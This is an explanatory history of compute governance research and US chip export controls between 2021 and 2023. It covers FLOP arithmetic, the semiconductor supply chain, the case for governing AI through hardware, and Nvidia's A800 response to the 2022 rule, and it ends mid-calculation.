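# Compute governance as a research programme in AI policy organizations, 2021–2023

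## What compute is and why policy researchers began to study it

Compute governance means using access to chips, data centres and cloud services to reach AI policy goals. "Compute" is engineers' shorthand for computing power and the hardware that supplies it. Western governments had restricted exports of powerful computers since the Cold War. Between 2021 and 2023, a few dozen researchers at universities, think tanks and non-profit institutes developed a broader proposal that governments could use the hardware to govern advanced AI as a whole, including who builds it and under what conditions. The United States restricted sales of AI chips to China in October 2022, and a year later an executive order required developers to report very large training runs to the government.

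### Chips, operations and speed

The main processor in a laptop works through a few streams of instructions at a time. Training a neural network, the kind of program behind nearly all current AI, consists mostly of multiplying and adding huge arrays of numbers, which can be split into many calculations that run at the same time. Graphics processing units (GPUs) have many small cores because drawing images on a screen also requires many simultaneous calculations. In *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Hwang (2018) treated the fit between GPUs and neural networks as a historical accident. In 2012, a neural network called AlexNet, running on GPUs, became the first entry in the ImageNet image-recognition contest with an error rate below 25 per cent, and much of the research field changed direction.

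Chip companies have since built processors, called AI chips, for this work alone. Examples include Nvidia's A100 and H100 and Google's tensor processing units, which cost up to tens of thousands of dollars each. *AI hardware*, a careers guide from 80,000 Hours, quotes semiconductor analyst Saif Khan's estimate that AI chips run AI algorithms tens to thousands of times faster and more efficiently than general-purpose processors. A thousandfold gain equals about 26 years of ordinary progress in general-purpose processors, so a developer cannot replace AI chips with a warehouse of office computers.

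A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. FLOPs measure an amount of work, while FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, measures how fast a chip works. The two terms look almost alike in print, and Lennart Heim, a computer engineer who became the best-known researcher in this field, said in *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023) that he had been fighting with newspapers over the difference. The difference also matters in law. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) notes that the executive order of October 2023 set one reporting duty for models trained with more than 10^26 operations and another for computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second.

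A worked example shows how the units fit together. An H100 has a nominal speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s. A day has 86,400 seconds, so one chip can do 8.64×10^19 FLOP in a day. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, took 3.14×10^23 FLOP to train. Therefore:

3.14×10^23 FLOP ÷ 8.64×10^19 FLOP per chip-day ≈ 3,600 chip-days

One H100 would take about ten years to do the job, and a thousand would take less than four days. OpenAI used older, slower chips. By the same arithmetic, the 10^26 operations in the executive order would take 10,000 H100s nearly four months, or about 1.16 million chip-days.

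These are best cases, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. At 40 per cent of nominal speed, training GPT-3 would take about 9,000 chip-days. Nominal speed also depends on the length of the numbers being processed. An H100 is faster at 8-bit arithmetic than at the 16-bit arithmetic used here, so a regulation that sets a speed limit has to specify the number length.

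Training is the stage in which a developer feeds a model large amounts of data and adjusts its internal values until it performs well. Inference is the use of the finished model, such as when a chatbot answers a question. A single answer takes little compute, and one copy of a large model needs perhaps a few dozen chips, but popular models serve millions of people. Sastry and colleagues collected estimates that inference took 60 per cent of the energy Google spent on machine learning between 2019 and 2021, and 90 per cent of the AI workload at Amazon's cloud business. So most AI chips are running inference at any moment, even though the largest single jobs they run are training runs.

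Most proposals from 2021–2023 nevertheless focused on training, partly for the practical reason that there were few training jobs of the largest kind. Heim guessed in 2023 that fewer than 100 organizations worldwide, and probably fewer than 30, were ordering more than a thousand chips for a couple of months at a time.

### From chip design to cloud rental

Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, works out how the circuits should do their arithmetic. It owns no chip factory, so it sends its designs to a manufacturer, usually the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Heim put TSMC's share of the world's most advanced chips at about 90 per cent in 2023, with Samsung and Intel as the other significant manufacturers.

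Inside the factory, machines use light to print circuit patterns onto discs of silicon. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes machines that can produce and aim it. According to 80,000 Hours, a generator in each machine shoots out 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second. A laser hits each droplet twice, first to shape it and then to turn it into a plasma that gives off the light, and a series of extremely smooth mirrors guides the beam to the silicon. Each machine is the size of a living room and costs about $150 million. Heim said that Japanese firms spent billions trying to build a competitor and failed.

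After printing, TSMC or a contractor packages the chips by cutting up the disc and mounting them for use. The most advanced chips are mounted together with their memory. Nvidia gets the finished product back and sells it. Most of the skills and machines for the whole process are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and Japan.

The buyers pack the chips tightly in data centres, because high-speed links work only over short cables, and the buildings therefore need power on an industrial scale. Sastry and colleagues give the example of an Amazon cluster of 20,000 H100s. A server with eight of these chips draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the cluster needs more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. The largest sites have a capacity above 100 megawatts, and there were only around 140 of them in 2023.

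Most AI developers rent capacity in data centres rather than owning them. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate this rental market outside China. By early 2024, most major developers of large models either belonged to one of these three companies or had a partnership with one.

Some stages of the supply chain have far fewer suppliers than others. ASML has no competitor and TSMC has few. Nvidia leads its market, but Google designs its own chips, and a customer turned away by one cloud company can try another. The stages with the fewest suppliers are also the least specific to AI. ASML's machines also make chips for phones and laptops, so a government that cuts off a country's supply of the machines affects far more than AI training. A cloud company can cut off one customer without affecting others, but only if it knows who the customer is.

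### Before 2021

Policy papers of the 2010s mentioned hardware mainly to explain why AI had suddenly improved. Hwang, then a research affiliate at the MIT Media Lab, cited a 2016 White House report that named more powerful computers as one of three causes of recent progress but did not discuss them further. He thought this left out most of what mattered about hardware. Chips also influence where AI can run and who controls it, and they come from an international supply chain that governments already treated as a national security matter. He ended by discussing the prospects for using hardware as a policy tool. Sastry and colleagues later credited him as among the first to see hardware's importance, though he had not explored its role in governance in as much detail as they did.

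In the same year Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI published "AI and Compute", which found that the computation used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. That pace did not last, and later data from the research group Epoch show a doubling about every six months between 2010 and 2023. Chip performance per dollar doubles only every two to two and a half years, so developers made up the difference by buying many more chips. To people interested in policy, the trend suggested that frontier AI was becoming like heavy industry, expensive and with few participants. In *Day 2 Opening Remarks*, a talk at a conference on technical AI policy, Heim (2025) said that his own work had started from this trend.

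Concrete proposals came in 2020 with "Toward Trustworthy AI Development", by Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, and a large group of co-authors. The paper covered how developers could make claims that outsiders could check. Its hardware chapter recommended security features for AI chips, precise accounting of the compute used in a project, and public money for computing at universities. Heim highlighted the accounting recommendation in *Transformative AI and Compute*, an annotated reading list, noting that companies rarely reported their training compute, partly because they had no common standard for doing so. These suggestions were mild, and nobody was yet talking about licences.

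The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, studied compute as a national security issue. Its researcher Ben Buchanan popularized the phrase "AI triad" for data, algorithms and computing power in a 2020 paper for security policymakers. His colleague Khan examined the semiconductor supply chain component by component to find where the United States and its allies had the most leverage. Brundage and his co-authors wrote about the same chips, but they wanted AI companies to be able to prove their claims about themselves, while Khan's analysis was useful to a government considering its policy toward China.

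Heim's 2021 essay series *Transformative AI and Compute* presented compute governance as a subfield of AI governance. Most of the subfield's components already existed by then, but people still had to bring them together.

### The organizations and their money

Heim did much of that work at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in Oxford. According to GovAI, Allan Dafoe founded the centre in 2018 within the university's Future of Humanity Institute, as the successor to smaller groups at Yale and Oxford, and it became an independent non-profit in 2021. Heim arrived on a three-month fellowship, stayed as a researcher, and had left for RAND by 2024. GovAI's *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024) reports 2023 spending of $3.9 million and names Open Philanthropy as the largest funder to date, with a forthcoming commitment that would cover most of the centre's costs for two years.

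Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is the foundation through which the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna give away most of their money. It had long regarded advanced AI as a possible cause of global catastrophe, and it funded much of this field. Jason Matheny, a former head of the US intelligence community's research agency, started CSET in 2019 with $55 million from the foundation. Jaime Sevilla and several collaborators set up Epoch in 2022 to collect data on AI trends, again with Open Philanthropy as the main backer.

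The older institutions had other income. Michèle Flournoy and Kurt Campbell, both former Pentagon officials, founded the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington in 2007, and its donors include defence contractors and technology companies. RAND began as a research arm of the US Air Force after the Second World War and still gets most of its money from government contracts. Matheny took it over in 2022. Open Philanthropy has made grants to both RAND and CNAS for work on AI. At Cambridge, the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn created the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in 2012. Tallinn later became an early investor in the AI company Anthropic. The Leverhulme Trust funded a sister institute, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, from 2016. CSER's *What role can "compute" play in AI governance?*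 lists both Cambridge centres among the institutions behind the 2024 paper by Sastry and colleagues.

Agreement among GovAI, CSET and Epoch is weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected organizations, because the three shared a funder that had its own view. The shared funding does not make their figures wrong, and most of the figures can be checked. It matters more for the choice of research questions. Much effort went into catastrophic misuse of future models, for example, and little into the prices that cloud companies charge.

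Ties to AI companies are more awkward. The 2024 paper has nineteen co-authors, five of whom worked at OpenAI, including Sastry, the lead author. GovAI's summary for general readers, *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, concedes that this would make people suspect a bias toward developers and calls the suspicion healthy. GovAI's annual report also lists three notable staff departures, two of them to Anthropic. It is not obvious which way such ties would push a researcher, because rules for the biggest training runs would burden OpenAI and Anthropic first but could also keep smaller competitors out.

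Very few people did all this work. 80,000 Hours estimated that in mid-2023 the equivalent of 3 to 12 people were working full-time on forecasting AI progress with a focus on hardware, and another 10 to 20 on other compute governance projects. Erich Grunewald, who wrote the 80,000 Hours guide containing this rough estimate, asked around, added up the people he knew of and allowed for some he had missed. He was also counting his own colleagues. *How Expertise in AI hardware Can Help with AI Governance*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), connects the guide to his work on its compute governance team. He included only people motivated by reducing existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster, which leaves out many of Washington's export-control specialists. An earlier 80,000 Hours estimate, cited in *Estimating the Current and Future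 Number of AI Safety Researchers*, put everyone working on existential risk from AI in 2022 at about 300, with a range of 100 to 1,500.

Nobody seems to have made a similar count for 2021. Epoch did not exist yet and Heim was only starting out, so the same narrow definition would probably have covered fewer than ten people. Speaking to an audience of 200 or 300 in 2025, Heim recalled that technical AI policy as a whole had been a niche when he began four or five years earlier.

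### Three camps

Heim's reading list divides the uses of compute as a policy lever into monitoring, restricting access and promoting access, and the people involved fell into roughly the same three groups. The first wanted governments to oversee developers by knowing who was training the largest models and being able to set conditions. GovAI and the Cambridge centres did much of this work. The second group, strongest among the national security think tanks in Washington, wanted to deny advanced chips to rivals, above all China. The third wanted the state to supply computing power to researchers who could no longer afford what companies had. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI made the best-known case for this in 2021.

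Many people belonged to more than one camp. When the British government asked in 2022 how it should expand the country's computing capacity, Heim and his GovAI colleague Markus Anderljung answered that it should favour research on safety and on how models work internally, and prevent irresponsible users from getting access.

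## The argument for governing AI through its hardware

Most of what goes into an AI model is information, which anyone with a copy can copy again. Researchers who wanted governments to oversee AI developers therefore built their case on hardware, the one physical ingredient. An early, very short version of the argument appears in *Some AI Governance Research Ideas* (Anderljung and Carlier, 2021), a collection of project suggestions from people at GovAI for junior researchers. Four of its entries concern compute: compute funds, compute providers as a point of control, China's access to advanced chips, and an analysis of who the providers are.

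One entry, excerpted in Effective Thesis' guide to research topics, *Governance of artificial intelligence*, called compute "a very promising node for AI governance". The writer argued that powerful systems would probably need massive amounts of compute, especially if the scaling hypothesis proved correct, meaning that the same methods keep yielding more capable models as developers add data and computing power. Compute also seemed easier to govern than the other inputs. The writer then asked whether governments should set up compute funds, so the argument for oversight was background to a question about subsidies. Anderljung and Carlier made no strong claims for any of the ideas and warned that each represented only its writer's views.

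Heim explained the reasons in his essays on transformative AI from the same year. Computing hardware takes up space, and supercomputer centres the size of a football field were already normal. It needs a lot of electricity, and water for cooling. A few cloud companies held much of it, and Google offered its own AI chips only for rent. The chip supply chain was also narrow. Heim contrasted hardware with talent, ideas and data on these points, and added that researchers could measure compute in a way they could not measure data or algorithmic progress. He spent about 300 hours on the series, partly to find out whether the subject suited him, and rated his confidence as between exploratory and a best guess.

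Heim also reported, after talking to people in AI governance, that they agreed more about what to do with compute than about goals elsewhere in the field. They wanted to restrict access for "less cautious actors", but had not agreed on any particular policy. The phrase can describe a careless company or a foreign government, which would call for very different laws. In a footnote, he thought it somewhat likely that within the next few decades governments would restrict exports of AI hardware more harshly, which happened about a year later, and might even classify it legally as weapons.

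### Compute compared with the other inputs

Sastry and colleagues drafted the mature version of the argument in 2023 and published it in February 2024. Its premises are that compute matters a great deal for the most capable models and that governments can control compute.

Sastry and colleagues base their case for the importance of compute largely on scaling laws, which are measurements of how a model's error falls as developers increase compute, data and model size. The relationship has roughly followed a power law, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by about the same proportion. A developer can therefore estimate the error of a larger training run before paying for it. For a language model, the error measures how badly it predicts the next word, and a particular skill can improve suddenly even while that error falls smoothly. A regulator who knows a model's training compute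 therefore knows roughly where it ranks but much less about what it can do. Sastry and colleagues also considered only deep learning, the training of large neural networks, which takes an unusual amount of compute. They admit that this biases their analysis towards finding compute important.

The case that governments can control compute starts with its visibility. The data centres used for frontier training can cost billions of dollars, and their builders need permits and an allocation of power. Most are probably easy to spot in satellite images, though an owner could put one underground or inside another industrial site. Most large data centres also house general-purpose servers, so satellite images do not show whether anyone inside is training AI.

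Compute is also excludable. While one person is using a chip at full capacity, nobody else can use it, and whoever holds the chip can unplug it. Published algorithms are harder to restrict because deleting the original leaves the copies in place. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption method.

Chips are easy to count, and their specification sheets list their speed and memory. Heim said in his June 2023 interview with Wiblin and Harris that data is harder to measure. A developer can report having 700 gigabytes of text, but text from Wikipedia is generally better training material than text from Reddit, and there is no agreed scale for quality. Talent is even harder to measure. Citation counts are one option, but they favour older researchers.

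Counting chips gives an upper limit on what someone can have trained. One of Heim's examples was a customer who wants 5,000 chips for six months. If they are H100s, at the nominal speed of 10^15 FLOP/s:

5,000 chips × 10^15 FLOP/s × 1.57×10^7 seconds ≈ 7.9×10^25 FLOP

At a more realistic 40 per cent of nominal speed, the total is about 3.1×10^25 FLOP. Epoch estimates that training GPT-4 took 2×10^25 FLOP. A regulator who knew only the chip count and the dates could be sure that this customer had not used ten times GPT-4's training compute, but could not set a lower limit. The customer might have trained ten small models, or trained none and used the chips to answer chatbot queries for the six months.

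The fourth property is the concentrated supply chain, which makes the other three easier to use. Sastry and colleagues compare it with nuclear trade. Some steps in making AI chips have a single manufacturer, while between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the goods with both civilian and military uses covered by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of governments that coordinates nuclear export rules.

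Sastry and colleagues rate the inputs to AI, and the finished model, on all four properties:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

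These ratings are judgements, and some depend on the publishing habits of the time. Algorithms were hard to withhold partly because AI researchers published nearly everything. By mid-2023, as Heim noted, OpenAI and Google had stopped describing the design of their largest models. A company can keep an algorithm secret from its competitors for a while, so the contrast between controllable hardware and uncontrollable information was less sharp than in 2021.

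### Three uses

Researchers also had to explain what a government would do with this control. The Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Lennart Heim on Compute Governance* (April 2023) had separate segments on monitoring, restricting and subsidising, the three uses on Heim's reading list. By June, Heim was speaking of knowledge, distribution and enforcement. Sastry and colleagues settled on visibility, allocation and enforcement, and sketched several policies under each. The co-authors disagreed about which of these policies, if any, were desirable.

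Visibility means knowing who is developing advanced AI and with what resources. The October 2023 executive order sought this visibility by requiring reports on the location and computing power of AI clusters. Officials can use this information to list the firms able to train a frontier model and make a reasonable guess about who will join them. They still do not know who is renting the machines, so the proposal is paired with identity checks on cloud customers. The reports would also be an attractive target for spies because they would hold several companies' secrets in one place.

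Allocation means changing who gets compute, or when. The boldest suggested policy is a "compute reserve". A government, or a group of them, would buy most or all of the leading manufacturers' best chips at market price, then sell or lease them at whatever pace it thought safe. It might review the evidence every six months. If progress looked too fast, it might give each buyer half of its order and keep the other half until at least the next review, perhaps renting it out for graphics work. Sastry and colleagues compare this with oil reserves and central banks. They see one advantage over a simple cap on chip production, which would discourage companies from building factories. But stored chips, unlike stored oil, lose value as better ones come out. The reserve would also need a lot of money at the start and would probably raise chip prices.

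Enforcement means preventing or punishing violations of the rules. One proposal is a chip that communicates at full speed only with a fixed group of other chips. Frontier training needs thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, so a buyer could use one group normally but could not efficiently combine many groups for frontier training. A government could then allow sales to customers it did not fully trust. GovAI noted in its summary that no such chips existed. Engineers would also have to find a limit on communication speed that stopped large training runs without hindering other work that uses many chips.

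### The chips and their market

Heim distinguished the lasting advantages of compute from those that depended on circumstance. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, he called excludability and quantifiability "fundamental features", and the narrow supply chain a "state of affairs" that was fortunate but could change. He did not expect it to change soon, because he regarded advanced chips as the most complex product people have ever made.

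That division is mostly right, but excludability needs a qualification. The power to exclude belongs to whoever has the chip. A cloud company can end a customer's access at any moment, but a government has a much harder time excluding anyone once a chip has left the country, as Heim acknowledged. Governments therefore depend on manufacturers to refuse sales and on cloud companies to refuse rentals. Excludability is useful to them mainly because there are so few of these companies. If there were thousands, each chip would be just as excludable in principle, but controlling them all would be impractical.

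Although a single AI chip is easy to hide, a large cluster is hard to hide because its chips have to sit close together. Sastry and colleagues warned that better methods of splitting one training run across several smaller sites would make it harder to detect. Researchers could develop such methods without any change in the chips or in the companies that make them.

The argument also requires that regulators can tell AI chips from other chips, a condition missing from the list of four. Otherwise a rule meant for AI laboratories would also cover phones and washing machines. The separation was very clear in 2022, when Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1 per cent of the advanced chips produced and about one in 400,000 of all chips. It exists because manufacturers choose to build special chips for AI, but someone could in principle link many gaming processors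 together instead and accept the loss of performance.

### Chips and uranium

Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and the political scientist Graham Allison argued in 2023 that arms control would be much harder for AI than for nuclear weapons. They reasoned that nuclear weapons were physical, countable and required complex infrastructure to make, while the major advances in AI happened in people's minds. Sastry and colleagues quote this argument, and much of their paper is in effect a reply to it, since chips are also physical and countable.

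In an appendix they compare AI training with uranium enrichment. Both processes are slow and expensive, and their results can be used for peaceful or harmful purposes. Nuclear inspectors concentrate on enrichment because it determines how quickly a state could produce enough material for one weapon. AI inspectors might concentrate on data centres in the same way, since chips are comparable to centrifuges. They find the history of nuclear controls encouraging and credit the controls with helping to keep the number of nuclear states low. But they add that governments built those controls over decades, usually in response to crises. Unlike uranium, chips also give off no radiation that customs officers could detect.

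A more serious difference is that someone who steals the design of a nuclear weapon still has to obtain the uranium, whereas someone who steals a model's weights, the internal values that training produced, does not need the data centre that produced them. The same is true of anyone who downloads weights that a developer has published. Running a copy takes a small fraction of the training compute. Controls on training can delay a dangerous model and help a government find out who is making it, but they do little to control the model once its weights have been stolen or published. Sastry and colleagues concede this and treat it as a reason for strong cybersecurity and for having rules in place early.

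### Easy to govern and worth governing

The four properties are unrelated to danger. Large passenger ships have all four, since they are detectable, countable and easy to withhold from a buyer, and few shipyards can make them. To show that governments should control compute, and not only that they can, the argument needs two further premises. The gravest risks must come from models that take a lot of compute to train, and waiting for a model to cause harm must be too late.

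In 2023, Heim made the link between risk and compute an explicit step in the argument. He argued that compute was governable, then said that the case also needed the claim that governing compute would govern AI, which he supported with the scaling laws. Sastry and colleagues accept that the link is imperfect, since some specialised models, for example in biology, might be dangerous despite modest training compute.

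The premise about timing goes against how most regulation works. Governments usually let companies develop what they like, then restrict sales of unsafe products or hold the maker liable for damage. Sastry and colleagues admit that the properties of compute do not establish that governing it is necessary, because rules on the use of AI might achieve similar results. But they doubt that such rules would be enough against the worst risks. Copies of a model can spread to many computers, including those of criminals and hostile states, and no regulator could find them all. A model could also do damage without being widely used. A single user could get it to design a pathogen and pass the design on, and a model that was never released could still do harm from inside the company that developed it. Sastry and colleagues cite the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent, since it controls the ingredients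 of chemical weapons as well as the weapons.

Heim openly acknowledged that a government that requires permission before training has to believe a model's mere existence is dangerous, even though there is no model yet to examine. He told Wiblin and Harris that most people would say the developer should just not deploy it. A figure like 10^25 FLOP sounded dangerous to him because he had learned which models it corresponded to, and he did not expect everyone to feel the same. The disagreement is about theft, leaks and what a model might do during training, and knowing how chips work does not settle it.

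Compute is easy to control, which is a good reason to choose it once a government has decided to regulate AI through its inputs, but not a reason to make that decision. Sastry and colleagues conclude only that compute is a good lever where governing AI's inputs is warranted. The properties that make compute easy to control would serve an authoritarian government just as well, and GovAI concedes in its summary that "some things are better ungoverned".

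### How long it would work

By June 2023 Heim had come to think that compute governance was "not self-sufficient", as he told Wiblin and Harris. He said people used to talk as if it would solve the whole problem of governing AI. A government could impose requirements on everyone above a compute threshold, but specialists in other areas would have to work out what to require.

He also expected even this limited usefulness to fade. Wiblin asked when someone might be able to train a model like GPT-4 for $100,000, when the original had cost about $100 million. That is a thousandfold reduction, or roughly ten halvings. Heim assumed that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given result every year, a rate that researchers had measured in computer vision, and that the price of compute halved every two years. Together these make one and a half halvings a year:

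10 halvings ÷ 1.5 halvings per year ≈ 6.7 years

Heim's rounded estimate was seven to eight years, or about 2030 to 2031. He suspected the true date would be later, because good ideas might become harder to find and the rate of progress seen in computer vision might not hold for language models. Companies had also become secretive about their methods. Memory was improving more slowly than arithmetic speed, so an affordable chip might be fast enough for a large model but lack the memory to hold it.

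This did not reassure Wiblin, who replied that when costs fall exponentially, an obstacle that makes the task four times harder adds only a year or two (1.3 years by the arithmetic above). He thought an individual would certainly be able to do it within 15 years and perhaps within 10, and he added that many organizations could afford $1 million or $10 million much sooner. The more capable models that worried him would follow a few years after GPT-4.

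Heim answered that the leading developers would benefit from the same improvements. With better algorithms and cheaper chips, they could build stronger models on their existing budgets and stay ahead of everyone else. If governments regulated these developers well, the best models could help defend against misuse of the weaker ones that anybody could train. He called it an open research question whether defence would have the advantage. On this account, compute governance provides time to prepare for the spread of powerful models. Heim said he had seen no evidence yet that the world was on track to be ready.

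## The October 2022 chip export controls and what they changed for researchers

Heim hoped that compute governance would buy time to prepare for powerful AI, but the US government first used chip controls to hold back a rival state, China. On 7 October 2022 it issued a rule requiring a licence to sell the best AI chips to China from 21 October, and announced that it would refuse most applications. The requirement also covered foreign companies that relied on American technology. Researchers who had spent two years discussing compute as a possible policy tool now had a real case to study, though the rule put no duties on the companies developing AI in the United States.

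### The case for denial

People who wanted to deny chips to China began with the military and police uses of AI, such as planning operations, guiding weapons and tracking people through camera networks. They argued that these uses depend on advanced chips, and that nearly all such chips come from companies that the United States and its allies can regulate. CSET developed much of the argument about chip supply in 2020 and 2021. Carrick Flynn's "Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence" (2020) advised against new controls on general-purpose AI software and favoured controls on chipmaking machines. In the same year, Flynn and Saif Khan proposed that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan stop selling those machines to China. China would then have to keep importing advanced chips, and the exporting countries could refuse to sell them to particular buyers, such as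 weapons laboratories. Khan developed the proposal in "Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains" (2021).

Export bans that covered only military users had a poor record before October 2022. In *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* (2022), Gregory Allen, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) who had worked on AI strategy at the Pentagon, gave the example of China's National University of Defense Technology, which builds supercomputers for the military. The Obama administration stopped Intel from selling the university its high-end Xeon processors in 2015, but shell companies bought the chips instead, and the university's later machines still used the newest Xeons. According to CSIS's *Blocking China's Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security*, American companies had obeyed the ban on military customers, but reseller networks inside China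 reliably got the chips to the military anyway.

CSIS's *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls* also describes procurement records in which the Chinese government and military openly requested American chips for AI surveillance systems and military supercomputers. American companies had designed more than 90 per cent of the AI chips in Chinese data centres. Allen added that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", under which the armed forces can draw on the best commercial technology, made it pointless to sort buyers into civilian and military. On his reading, the Biden administration had concluded that it could only keep chips from the Chinese military by keeping them from everyone in China.

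President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, described the new thinking at a technology summit on 16 September, three weeks before the rule. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he said the United States used to follow a "sliding scale", trying to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips. Under the new standard, it is hard to justify selling China any chip that would help it catch up, even an older one that a company could previously have sold once something better existed.

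Sullivan also said that the technology restrictions imposed on Russia earlier that year had forced its military to use chips from dishwashers. He meant this as proof that export controls hurt, but it also suggests that a lot of military equipment can run on ordinary chips. The case for withholding an A100 therefore depends on the military uses that do need large amounts of compute, such as training large models, simulating nuclear explosions or searching huge volumes of surveillance data.

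### What the rule covered

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, published the rule as *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). Its stated reasons were military modernization, weapons of mass destruction and surveillance. It wrote, for example, that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions and to improve autonomous systems for electronic warfare.

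A chip fell under the new restriction if it met two conditions, one of which concerned processing performance. To meet that condition, a chip needed a score of 4,800 or more, calculated by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it was processing. Multiplying by length offsets the higher speeds that chips reach with short numbers. A chip reaches 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits. (Allen's paper gives the threshold as 300 trillion, which is correct only at 16 bits.) The seller had to use the highest score the chip could reach, based on the manufacturer's published figures.

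The other condition was interconnect speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. The threshold was 600 gigabytes per second, counting both directions but excluding traffic with the chip's working memory. Allen explained that this condition was meant to limit the rule to chips designed to work together in data centres. Chinese customers could still buy powerful processors for video game consoles.

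Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, so American law would not normally cover a shipment from there to China. BIS covered these shipments through the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export law to goods made abroad with certain American technology, software or equipment. Every advanced chip factory depends on American equipment, so the rule also covered powerful AI chips that a Chinese company designed itself and hired TSMC to make.

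Allen argued that the restrictions on chips made sense only together with those on chipmaking. Nvidia and its competitor AMD had disclosed the chip restrictions a month before the October rule, after the U.S. government wrote to them, and critics said the policy would help China in the long run. They reasoned that Chinese chip designers had struggled to find customers because Nvidia's products were better, and now the government was removing Nvidia from the market. Allen thought this reasoning was sound for the chip restrictions alone, but the October rule also made it harder for Chinese designers to get advanced chips manufactured abroad, for Chinese factories to make them at home, and for Chinese toolmakers to build the machines those factories would need.

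For the factories, BIS set technical limits on three kinds of chip. The restrictions applied to any factory in China making:

- logic chips, which do the processing, with non-planar transistors or at the 16/14-nanometre generation or better;
- NAND memory, used for long-term storage, with 128 layers or more;
- DRAM, used as working memory, at 18 nanometres or less.

An exporter who knew that an item would help make chips at such a factory needed a licence, even for goods that otherwise required none. China's leading manufacturer, SMIC, had begun mass production at 14 nanometres only that year, eight years after Intel. Allen saw the controls as a break with the old policy of staying two generations ahead, since the United States was now trying to push China below the level it had already reached.

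The restriction on "US persons" applied to American citizens, permanent residents and companies. Without a licence, they could no longer ship equipment to these factories, arrange such shipments or service the machines, even if the equipment had nothing American in it. Earlier rules had generally applied only to people who knew they were contributing to a weapons programme. BIS argued that military-civil fusion made this hard to know, so it required a licence whether or not the person knew what the chips were for. A commenter later objected that the restriction covered people who had never lived in the United States.

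A separate provision concerned supercomputers, which BIS defined as systems capable of at least 100 petaflops at 64 bits, or 200 at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet. A petaflop here is 10^15 FLOP/s, and the volume is about that of a hall 20 metres square and 3 metres high. An A100 can do up to 19.5 trillion 64-bit operations per second, so the calculation is:

100×10^15 FLOP/s ÷ 19.5×10^12 FLOP/s per chip ≈ 5,100 chips

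A cluster big enough for serious AI training could count as a supercomputer under the controls. The supercomputer provision also covered less powerful chips, but only if the seller knew they were going to a supercomputer.

### The A100 and the A800

Nvidia's data sheet for the A100 gives 624 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 312 trillion at 16 bits. It also lists speeds twice as high for calculations that skip zeros, which the test ignores. The two scores come out the same:

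624 × 8 = 4,992

312 × 16 = 4,992

The A100 was 4 per cent over the processing threshold. Its interconnect speed was 600 gigabytes per second, the minimum for the other condition.

The rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could keep selling in China with a chip that missed one. Lee (2022), in *Exclusive-Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls*, reported for Reuters in November that Chinese computer sellers were already advertising a replacement called the A800. Its interconnect ran at 400 gigabytes per second, a third slower than the A100's, and an analyst who saw the specifications called it a repackaged A100. The rule also covered chips that were "programmable" to reach 600, but Nvidia said customers could not program the A800 to exceed the limit. The company said production had begun in the third quarter. Its financial quarter ended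 in October, so the A800 was in production within weeks of the rule at the latest.

The test also set no upper limit on processing speed for chips with slower connections. The H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which gives it a score of around 16,000, more than three times the threshold. Nvidia also made a version of this chip for China, the H800, with slower connections.

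How much a Chinese developer lost by using A800s depended on how much its work relied on fast connections between chips. An analyst told Reuters that they were a clear downgrade for a data centre using thousands of chips together. A year later, BIS concluded that some chips outside its 2022 limits could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted ones. The A800 shows that cutting interconnect speed by a third was too little, but it does not test the much stricter design that Sastry and colleagues later discussed, in which a chip communicates at full speed only within a fixed group.

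### The October 2023 revision

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced new limits on 17 October 2023. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the interconnect condition and kept the processing threshold of 4,800, now called "total processing performance". Any data-centre chip at or above that figure needed a full licence for China, regardless of its interconnect. The A800 had the same processing speed as the A100, so it was over the limit.

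A threshold on processing alone would have left another way around the rule, because a company could sell more, smaller chips with the same combined power. BIS therefore added "performance density", the processing score divided by the area in square millimetres of the chip's advanced circuitry. A smaller chip built with the same technology has a lower score but about the same density. Suppose that Nvidia designed a chip with half the A100's score, 2,496. It would need a full licence if its density were at least 5.92, which means an area of at most:

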